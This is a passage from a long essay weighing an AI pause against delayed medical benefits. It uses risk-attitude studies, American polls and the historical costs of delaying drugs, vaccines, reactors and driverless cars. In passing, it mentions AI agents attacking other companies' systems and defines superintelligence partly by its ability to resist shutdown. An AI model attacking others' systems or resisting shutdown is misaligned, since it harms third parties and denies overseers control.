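Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff carried out one of the 13 in 1984. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than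 the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

There can be good reasons for this preference. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. He thought they should fly together, because each person's chance of survival is the same either way and the family is much less likely to be bereaved. Extinction would also leave nobody to grieve, but hardly anyone would consider that an advantage.

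Fairness explains some of the other answers. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. An equal dose for everyone would leave each islander with a 10% chance of dying. A double dose for the 50 northerners would lower their risk to 5% and leave the southerners with 15%. Ten people would die on average either way. All but one of the respondents chose the equal dose. Rheinberger and Treich count this as a preference for the more catastrophic risk, because the number of deaths varies more when everyone gets the same dose. But the standard deviation is 3.0 deaths instead of 2.96, a difference so small that people almost certainly chose the equal dose because it was fair.

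Some of the results conflict. Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one member of a group of 100 to save the rest, or let each of the 100 run a 1% risk of death. Of the 118, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the study, 42 of 53 people preferred the 1% risk for everyone. Officials may think differently from the public. In one study, 22 senior French administrators were strongly catastrophe averse. In another, members of the Swedish public preferred preventing frequent accidents that each killed one person to preventing rare large ones, while Swedish administrators were evenly divided.

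In the earlier example, launching AI today and pausing for a year both led to about 820 million expected deaths, but launching was the more catastrophic option. Someone who felt about AI the way most of Jones-Lee and Loomes's respondents felt about trains would therefore launch.

But most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and their results may not apply to billions. In a study of road safety, Rheinberger estimated that people judged the badness of an accident by the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. By this formula, an accident that kills six people is about as bad as 4.5 separate deaths, and the deaths of all 8.2 billion people are only as bad as about 213 million separate deaths. The second result is hard to believe, and the road study doesn't support it, because its scenarios involved between one and six deaths a year.

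Respondents in Rheinberger's research also said a planner should answer for many small accidents, but they saw rare large ones as random. A company that deliberately built a dangerous superintelligence could not excuse a resulting catastrophe as random.

People may also care less about each additional death as the total grows, an effect psychologists call "psychophysical numbing". Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that as the number of people at risk increased, participants became largely insensitive to how many lives a programme would save. In the AI debate, this could lead people to underweight either the risk of catastrophe or the benefits of new treatments. Eight billion deaths may not feel much worse than eight million, and a treatment that saved 10,000 people a day may seem minor beside a daily toll of 170,000.

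### Nuclear disasters and fossil fuels

One of the three results in favour of catastrophe aversion comes from Itaoka and colleagues (2006), who asked people to choose between policies that would reduce deaths from nuclear and fossil-fuel power. The policies varied in cost, in the chance of a nuclear disaster and in the disaster's death toll, which ran into the thousands. People were willing to pay about 60 times as much to avoid a death in a nuclear disaster as to avoid a routine death from fossil-fuel power.

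Itaoka and colleagues found that people focused on how many a disaster would kill and neglected its probability, so we can't conclude that they thought each death in a disaster was 60 times as bad. Suppose a woman would pay £10 to remove the risk of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, whether its chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. On average she prevents ten deaths in the first case and a tenth of a death in the second, so she pays 100 times as much per death prevented when the accident is less likely.

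Rheinberger and Treich attribute the difference between the nuclear and road studies to the feelings the two dangers arouse. A nuclear disaster is rare and people can do little to control it, while driving is familiar and drivers have some control. Fear of the word "nuclear" can't be the whole explanation, because Itaoka and colleagues found that the word had no effect on what people would pay. Mentioning fossil fuels did lower the amount.

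An AI catastrophe is more like a nuclear disaster than a car crash, since it would be unfamiliar and out of most people's control. The electricity study may therefore be a better guide to how the public will react to AI. But neglecting probability is a bad way to decide on a pause. Someone who did so would be equally willing to wait for research whether it lowered the risk from 10% to 5% or from 0.01% to 0.005%. By the earlier calculation for people now alive, a year's wait would be well worth it in the first case, but in the second it would be worth it only if AI would have prevented very few deaths.

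### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Derek Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a nearly total war than between that war and extinction. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with about 2,500 British and American participants. The participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone.

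People generally ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But when asked whether the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction was worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction, under a quarter chose the second step, which supports Parfit's claim that most people would choose the first. The majority's answer makes sense if only deaths matter, because with today's population the first step would kill about 6.6 billion people and the second another 1.6 billion.

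The answers changed a lot when the researchers mentioned the future. When they told another group to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from near-extinction and go on to a long future, about half thought the second step was worse. Among people who read that the future would be far better than the present, the share rose to about three-quarters. Nearly half also thought the second step was worse when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that people usually concentrate on the immediate death and suffering and overlook the long-term consequences.

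The result doesn't show which answer people would give after hearing both sides. The reminder about the future is an argument for one side, and a reminder about patients dying today might have moved people the other way. The result does suggest that most people, without a reminder, are closer to counting deaths among the living than to Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, and so would support a pause only if it lowered the risk by much more than one in a billion.

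Supporters of superintelligence often promise an extraordinarily good future. People who believe this may become more willing to accept some danger from AI, but they may also see extinction as a much greater loss.

### Polls on slowing, pausing and banning

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people, of whom 57% thought AI development was too fast, 26% thought its speed was right, 2% thought it was too slow and 15% weren't sure. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The seven-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because the October figures leave almost no room for people who were unsure. Without those people, the March figure for "too fast" is 67%.

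In Bostrom's model, the old have more reason to hurry than the young. The polls don't clearly show that people think this way. In the October poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, which fits the model. But in the March poll, people under 35 were more often optimistic than pessimistic about AI's future, while people over 65 were slightly more often pessimistic. Neither question mentioned medicine or lifespan, so people may have been thinking about jobs.

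Large majorities in surveys want AI to be proven safe first. The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", and 76% said yes and 12% said no. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that 64% of American adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proven it safe. Only 5% wanted developers to build it "as quickly as possible". A literal demand for proof could mean waiting forever. Many respondents may have meant something more like a drug trial, since about three-quarters wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals.

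Three polls from September 2026 show how much the answers depend on the proposal. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes one that Politico commissioned from the research firm Public First. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports another, by Reuters and Ipsos. In the third, covered by Common Dreams, Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

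| Pollster | Sample | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce its risks | 48% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Slow AI development | 55% |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% |

In the Politico poll, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. In the Reuters poll, 13% thought slowing down would be bad, and another 32% were unsure or didn't answer.

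The most drastic proposal was the most popular, which is odd if people differ only in how much AI they want. One explanation is that the bill offers safety rules in return for the pause, since advanced development would stop only until a new federal regulator had set them. The bill also defines superintelligence partly by its ability to resist human attempts to shut it down. A voter might support banning such a machine and still welcome a very capable AI that followed instructions. Because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, we can't tell how many people would support each separately.

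*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, found less support for a ban. In its survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules at all. Support for banning data centres fell by 19 points when voters were also offered the option of a data centre with mandatory safeguards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question. Offering a middle option clearly affected the answers, but part of the difference from the Data for Progress result could be a real change of opinion, because OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems in July.

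CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, but wording may also explain this result. The podcast host Rodriguez (2026) thinks many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could reject "stopping AI" and still support a ban on superintelligence, which would let them keep the chatbot.

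### The reported majority for a halt

Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, wrote in Townhall (2026) that a majority in a September poll, "Trump voters included", supported an immediate halt to superintelligence development. He added that 63% of people in another poll believed the technology could destroy humanity. He didn't name either pollster.

The 63% matches the Politico poll. It adds together the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. "Could destroy" is a fair summary, but most of those people did not expect it to happen.

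The majority for a halt is harder to trace. It can't come from the same Politico poll, where 48% of all respondents and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. The closest match is the 68% in the Data for Progress poll, but that question was about a particular bill that included a halt among other measures. Thayer's claim is therefore plausible for voters as a whole, but the polls behind it don't show that most Americans, or most Trump voters, want all development of advanced AI to stop at once.

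A September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute had a similar result, with 63% of voters saying that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. More recently, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported another study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

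### Fear without priority

People who say they fear extinction don't always treat it as urgent. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Some of these voters may feel powerless, although Jain's title suggests indifference. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told an Associated Press reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may have said "likely" without much conviction.

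People can also fail to prevent a disaster that they all want to avoid. Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six players €40 each and asked them to contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If a group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost everything. If each player gave €2 per round, they were all sure to keep €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody gave anything. The players could not talk to each other, and only five of the ten groups reached the target. Groups did much better in later versions that allowed communication. An AI company that wants slower progress but fears that its rivals won't slow down is in a similar position.

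### The missing question about cures

No published survey appears to have asked people to weigh a stated probability of extinction against cures or longer life. Pollsters usually mention a different downside of caution. Reuters and Ipsos, for instance, asked whether safe development or staying ahead of other countries was more important, and 73% chose safety. The result doesn't show how respondents would weigh safety against a cure for a parent's cancer.

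The closest question comes from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), in which 35.6% of Americans agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. In the same survey, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits. Many people evidently give the benefits some weight. But the questions did not specify a probability of disaster, and they concerned AI in general rather than superintelligence.

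People also disagree about how much AI will help medicine. Americans in the CBS News poll were optimistic about scientific advances, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided over AI's effect on health care. Someone who expects few cures from AI will see little reason to accept a risk to get them.

A researcher could ask people to choose between launching a superintelligence now, with a 10% chance that everyone dies, and waiting a year, with a 9% chance. Half the sample would read that 63 million people whom the AI could have saved would die during the wait, and the other half that 8.14 billion people would survive it. These descriptions are equivalent, but earlier experiments suggest that they would produce different answers. James Druckman repeated the disease experiment with a version that gave both the deaths and the lives saved. In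 that version, 43% of people chose the certain programme, compared with 68% of those who read only about lives saved and 23% of those who read only about deaths. A survey on AI should give both figures too.

It would be riskier to ask people for the highest chance of extinction they would accept, a method that already caused trouble in the vaccine studies. Many people would answer zero, and some of them would still choose to launch if asked to compare two risks.

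### What a majority could authorise

Polls matter most for judging whether the public consents to building superintelligence. Olle Häggström asked that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds it. In the polls about its speed or about a pause, no more than about a third of Americans supported continuing at the present pace or faster. Whatever the exact support for a pause, the companies can't claim that the public has authorised them to continue. Americans are also only about 4% of the people a catastrophe would kill, so even a large American majority for building would not meet Häggström's condition.

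Supporters of a fast launch could object that pollsters described only half of the choice. That complaint is fair if pollsters say a pause will make the world safer and don't mention anyone who might die waiting. It would be equally unfair to tell people that a year's pause will lead to 63 million deaths without stating the assumption behind that figure. Someone who supports a pause after reading an accurate account of both dangers has given a much better informed answer than someone who merely agrees that AI should be safe.

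A legislature can still act on the views of a less informed majority, as it does on taxes and war. The 68% who supported the Sanders and Casar bill would give legislators some democratic authority to pause AI development, even if many of those supporters hadn't thought about delayed cures. But they could change their minds if a pause held up a promising treatment.

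## What earlier pauses and delays cost

Governments have delayed promising treatments and stopped vaccines, nuclear reactors and driverless cars that were already in use. In each case, officials feared the technology would do harm, while people went on dying from something it could have prevented. Researchers have since tried to estimate how many deaths these decisions caused or prevented.

### Slower approval of new drugs

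In 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe were already taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more. Before the company could satisfy her, doctors in Germany and Australia found that the drug caused severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, roughly 5,000 of them in West Germany. If Americans had taken it as freely as West Germans did, it would have injured about 16,000 children in the United States, where the usual count of victims is 17.

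Thalidomide is the best historical argument for delay. Delaying it also did very little harm, because the drug cured no fatal disease and doctors could prescribe other sedatives.

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove a new drug was effective as well as safe. Kelsey had already kept thalidomide off the market under the existing safety rules. The number of drugs with a new active chemical then fell from an average of 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Critics complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited for medicines that patients abroad could already get.

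In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs with the benefits they lost because useful drugs did not appear. He found that the lost benefits were far larger and that the law's net effect was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on everything Americans spent on medicines. According to the magazine Reason, he also considered the case for delay, estimating what two more years of compulsory testing would be worth if they prevented a disaster like thalidomide.

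Peltzman's main result is in money. Dale Gieringer tried to count lives in a 1985 article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation. He estimated that FDA delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra caution relative to other countries prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties.

The upper estimate is almost six times the lower one, and even the lower one is open to doubt. Most new drugs save few lives, so any total depends on how early a few exceptional ones would have arrived. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, although the decline was smaller. So the 1962 law probably explains only part of the fall in new drugs.

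Still, regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they will see who was harmed if they approve a drug like thalidomide but will never find out who died waiting for a good heart drug they delayed.

A regulator can also be too strict about one disease and too lenient about another. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the level of strictness that minimises the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. By convention, an ineffective drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. A 2015 version of the paper put the best limit for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, because the disease is so deadly and patients had no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient.

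Suppose that half of 100 candidate drugs work and that an ordinary trial detects 90% of the ones that work. At the 2.5% limit, the regulator approves about one useless drug and rejects five useful ones. If it raises the limit to 27.9% and keeps the trials the same size, it approves about 14 useless drugs but rejects almost none of the useful ones. Dying patients might well prefer the second policy, though how many did would depend on the side effects and price of the useless drugs, and on whether those drugs kept anyone from a better treatment.

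### The withdrawal of RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the late 1990s it killed 20 to 40 American children a year. Worldwide it killed about 600,000 a year, mostly in developing countries, according to a study cited by Genome Biology (2004).

The first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, won American approval in August 1998. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. According to *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency asked parents and doctors that month to postpone vaccination, and the manufacturer suspended distribution. In October, the agency's advisory committee voted to stop recommending the vaccine.

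Officials first put the risk at one in 2,500 vaccinated children, but MIT Technology Review reported that the best estimate about a year later was one in 10,000. At that rate, vaccinating the roughly four million babies born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 cases a year. American hospitals can usually treat the condition, and rotavirus was sending about 50,000 American children to hospital each year, so the decision was debatable even for the United States.

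Withholding the rotavirus vaccine from poor countries is very hard to defend. If all of the world's roughly 130 million newborns had received it each year, it would have saved 300,000 children a year and killed 13,000, even assuming that it prevented only half the deaths from rotavirus and that every case of intussusception it caused was fatal. About two-thirds of the students in Ritov and Baron's first vaccine experiment, many of whom showed omission bias, would have accepted worse odds.

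American officials were responsible for American children, and they did not forbid other countries from using RotaShield. But other governments were reluctant to give their children a vaccine that the United States had rejected. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) describes the effects abroad as foreseen but unintended, including in countries where the balance of risk and benefit was very different.

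Nobody knows how many children died because RotaShield was withdrawn. According to an article in MIT Technology Review, perhaps two million might die over five years while poor countries waited for a rotavirus vaccine. But the article's explanation for the wait was a shortage of money for field tests rather than fear of side effects, so the withdrawal can't be responsible for all those deaths. If RotaShield would have reached a tenth of the world's infants and halved their deaths from rotavirus, its absence led to about 30,000 deaths a year, or roughly 200,000 by the time replacements arrived in 2006. The true figure could be much lower, because poor countries often take many years to introduce a new vaccine.

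Researchers also disagreed about the risk itself. HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned* described a study of ten American states that found slightly fewer hospital admissions for intussusception during the months when children were receiving the vaccine. The epidemiologist Lone Simonsen suggested that RotaShield had mostly brought the condition on earlier in infants who would have developed it anyway. If she was right, the vaccine did much less harm than officials had feared.

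The withdrawal did lead to better evidence. The manufacturers of the two replacement vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants, whereas RotaShield's trials had included only about 10,000 vaccinated children. Later studies found that the replacements also carry a small risk of intussusception, but this time health authorities kept recommending them because the benefits were much larger than the risk.

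### The Covid vaccine suspensions of 2021

In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. WHO's European office said Covid was killing more than 20,000 people a week in its region at the time. By the end of the month, the British regulator had received reports of 79 cases of the clots, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses, or roughly one death per million doses.

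Most of the countries resumed vaccination within weeks, after the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, although several then limited the vaccine to older people. Denmark stopped using it permanently. Davide Faranda and colleagues (2021) modelled the suspensions in France and Italy and found that interrupting vaccination would cause far more deaths than the clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine.

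The estimate depends on how many doses a suspension prevents. If clinics give the postponed doses a week later, the direct loss is fairly small. The indirect loss could be larger, because people may refuse a vaccine that their government has suspended. In a YouGov poll that month, 61% of French people and 55% of Germans considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe. But governments might have lost even more trust if they had kept using the vaccine despite the reports, and nobody can observe whether they would have.

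The American suspension of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April 2021 is easier to defend. Regulators acted after learning that six women among nearly seven million recipients had developed similar clots and one had died. Covid was still killing hundreds of Americans every day, but two other vaccines accounted for more than 95% of the doses Americans had received, so most people could get one of those instead. During the ten-day pause, regulators found more cases and warned doctors that heparin, a standard clot treatment, could make these clots worse. They then allowed vaccination to resume, but restricted the vaccine in 2022, after more than 18 million doses and nine deaths from the clots.

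Regulators had also shown in 2020 how much could be gained by hurrying. *Peltzman Revisited*, a study of the costs of drug regulation, calculates that accelerated approval of the Covid vaccines had "unprecedented net benefits". Companies still tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before release. Much of the speed came from overlapping stages that usually run in sequence and from manufacturing doses before anyone knew whether they would work.

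### Closing nuclear reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Over the next 14 months Japan shut down all its other reactors for inspection, and kept nearly all of them closed until 2015. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that after Japan shut down its nuclear plants following the Fukushima accident, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which held 28% of the population. If the effect was the same everywhere else, the national total was about 4,600. The evacuation around Fukushima led to about 1,200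 deaths, and one projection put eventual deaths from radiation at 130. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

That comparison is not quite the right one for judging the decision, because the shutdown could do nothing for the victims of an accident that had already happened. Its benefit was the chance of preventing another. With earthquakes still possible and the safety rules under review, Japanese officials could reasonably think another accident was more likely than they had previously believed. The estimate leaves out deaths from the pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel, which would count against the shutdown. It also assumes that the shutdown caused the rise in prices, although imported fuel was expensive in those years for other reasons too.

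Germany also reacted to Fukushima by closing reactors, but permanently. Of the 17 it had in 2011, it shut eight almost at once and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a computer model on electricity data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the additional pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths, and the benefit from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste at $0.2 billion a year.

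The number of deaths is less certain than it looks, since death certificates don't attribute deaths to particular power stations. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the estimated cost of the deaths fell by half, from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. They preferred the higher figure because the monitor method covered fewer pollutants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. The phase-out may also have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster, but allowing for this in the model reduced the total cost only to $10.4 billion. In the version they published in 2022, they estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below the working paper's figure, with pollution deaths still accounting for most of it.

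They also calculated how likely a serious accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. The phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, and an accident like Fukushima might cost as much as $750 billion, so the chance of such an accident in Germany over that period would have to be one in three. They cite an estimate that there is an even chance of an accident at least that bad somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which suggests a risk of no more than about 1% over the 21 years.

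On these numbers, the phase-out was a mistake even for people who dislike risk much more than most. Yet 81% of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that supporters may have lacked information about the costs and benefits, and that a nuclear accident is much more visible than deaths from air pollution, which are hard to trace to any one power station. A defender of the phase-out could fairly reply that coal caused these deaths, and that Germany could have avoided many of them by closing its coal plants as well. But it did not close them, and a policy's cost depends on how people actually respond to it.

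### Waiting for safer driverless cars

Crashes killed more than 35,000 people on American roads in 2015, according to *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), and most crashes involve human error. Self-driving cars might prevent many such deaths, but they might also cause deaths that human drivers would have avoided. Regulators have to decide how safe the cars must be before companies can sell them widely.

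*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars on the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They varied assumptions such as how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. In the long term, waiting never saved lives under the conditions they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

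Cars 10% safer than human drivers would have prevented only about 3,500 deaths in 2015, even if they had replaced every human driver that year. Saving many more lives depends on putting such cars on the road sooner and letting them improve while they are in use.

That is also the weakest part of the argument, because a bad crash might turn the public or the government against the cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. No one has a good estimate of how many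 deaths the pause caused or prevented, but the number was probably very small because so few cars were involved.

Driverless fleets now provide better evidence than was available in 2017. By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven about 127 million miles in several American cities without a human at the wheel. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and about 80% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. If those figures are right, the cars have already passed the stricter of RAND's tests, at least for injuries.

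Waymo produced these figures itself, although it has published its methods and much of its data. Its cars drove only in places the company had chosen, so the figures may not apply to snowy country roads. The figures also don't yet show how often the cars kill people. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so we would expect only one or two deaths if humans had driven Waymo's distance. An earlier RAND study calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed people no more often than human drivers do. RAND therefore doubted that companies could ever prove the cars safe by road testing before release.

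People often want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver, not just slightly safer. *How safe is safe enough?* (Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants and gives two reasons. People distrust decisions made by algorithms, and most think they drive better than average. A man who believes he has half as many crashes as the average driver will see a car that is 20% safer than average as a step down, and he will be right if his opinion of himself is accurate. But many such drivers are wrong, and their caution also affects pedestrians and other motorists, who would be safer if the worst drivers let the car drive.

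The distrust of algorithms is harder to judge. Someone who would rather die through a stranger's carelessness than through a software fault is not obviously mistaken. But a rule based on her preference would cause other people, including some who do not share it, to die in crashes that the software would have avoided.

### What happens in place of the technology

In all these cases, the harm from stopping depended heavily on what people used instead. The Johnson & Johnson pause did little harm because Americans had other vaccines. Germany's phase-out was deadly because coal plants replaced so much of the lost electricity. During a pause on superintelligence, the substitutes would be existing AI and ordinary medical research.

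The cases also support the worry that a pause may last longer or spread further than intended. Most of Japan's reactors were still closed four years after the accident, and an American decision about RotaShield affected children in countries with far more to gain from the vaccine.

But the benefits in those cases were much better known than the benefits of superintelligence are. RotaShield prevented at least 80% of severe rotavirus illness in its main trials, and reactors had supplied Germany with electricity for decades. Nobody has tested a drug designed by a superintelligence. A historian can estimate how many children would have lived if an existing vaccine had reached them, but anyone estimating the harm from an AI pause must also guess whether the treatment would exist.

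The people at risk often had a choice, too. A patient with pancreatic cancer could refuse an experimental drug, and a passenger nervous about driverless cars could take an ordinary taxi. Pedestrians and people living near reactors had less choice, so their situation is closer to that of people at risk from AI. But even they could turn to courts and regulators for protection after the first accident.

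### A limit to the harm

The feared harm in these cases was limited, which matters greatly to the arithmetic. If Germany's phase-out led to 1,100 extra deaths a year for 21 years, the total was about 23,000. That is a terrible number of deaths to accept to avoid a small chance of another Fukushima. But suppose a reactor accident could have killed all 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only those lives, the phase-out would have been worthwhile if it removed even a 1 in 355,000 chance of such an accident. Someone can therefore think Germany was wrong to close its reactors and still support a pause on superintelligence.

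Because the harm was limited, people could also notice it and respond, which nobody could do after human extinction. Doctors identified thalidomide as the cause of the malformations after about four years of sales, and regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after only six reported cases. These responses came too late for the people already injured, but they protected others. Governments could also correct a mistaken pause, since European governments could restart vaccination once they had looked at the evidence.

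Societies can be slow to correct a harmful technology. Asbestos was in wide use for decades before most governments restricted it, and WHO estimates that past exposure still kills more than 200,000 people a year. A fair list of historical cases should include technologies that arrived too soon as well as too late. Even with asbestos, however, most people survived and could learn from the harm and pass laws against it.

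RAND's case for releasing self-driving cars early relies on engineers being able to study a crash and change the software in every other car. AI companies can learn the same way from systems whose failures humanity would survive, such as a program that misreads X-rays. Medicines and cars are fair comparisons for these systems, and the history of the drug lag is a good reason not to demand perfection from them. The comparison fails for a system whose first serious failure might kill everyone.

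### Why survival proves so little

Supporters of rapid AI development may point out that people have feared many new technologies and humanity has survived them all. That record is good evidence about dangers that kill some people and spare others, because survivors can count the victims, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

If a thousand planets each ran an experiment with a 50% chance of killing everyone, historians on the 500 or so that survived would record one experiment and no catastrophes. If the chance were only 1%, historians on about 990 planets would record the same thing, so none of them could tell from this record which risk their planet had taken. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

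Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can infer anything about a risk from having survived it. Suppose a historian begins by thinking that her planet's experiment was equally likely to have had a 1% or a 50% risk. By the ordinary rules of probability, surviving should lower her confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 34%, because survival was more likely under the lower one. Others argue that it should not change her mind, since she could not have observed anything else. Even on the first view, one survival leaves a great deal of doubt, and humanity has never launched a superintelligence.

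The closest historical case is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Beforehand, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not because the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. We think they were safe to go ahead mainly because of that calculation, which other physicists could check, rather than because we are still here. Nobody yet understands AI well enough to do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

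## How many lives an AI pause would cost

In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, its chief executive Dario Amodei told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called this timeline impossible. A year's delay in AI could lead to millions of additional deaths if Amodei is right, but would lead to few if his critics are right.

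### From a computer to a patient

An AI model can't cure anyone by itself. Researchers may use it to find a molecule that could treat a disease, but they then have to make the molecule and test it on cells and animals. Doctors test it on people, usually in three phases of increasing size. Regulators review the results, factories make the drug, and somebody has to pay for it.

Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* estimates that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion. Fewer than one in ten of the candidates that enter preclinical testing win approval. Human trials typically take seven years, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. AI can help researchers choose better drugs to test, but a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks still has to run until enough participants have had one.

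Some drugs fail for financial reasons even though they work. In *F Cancer*, Marcus discusses an essay by Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, who gives antibiotics as an example. Doctors must use new ones sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, which makes them unprofitable to develop. She also describes tanespimycin, a cancer drug on which further spending was hard to justify because it was difficult to manufacture and its patent would soon expire.

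Even a cheap and proven drug may not reach the people who need it. Doctors have had inexpensive pills for high blood pressure, a major cause of heart disease and stroke, for decades. Yet WHO estimates that fewer than a quarter of people with the condition have it under control. Many patients aren't getting the existing pills, and they might not get a better one invented by a superintelligence either.

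### What AI has done for medicine so far

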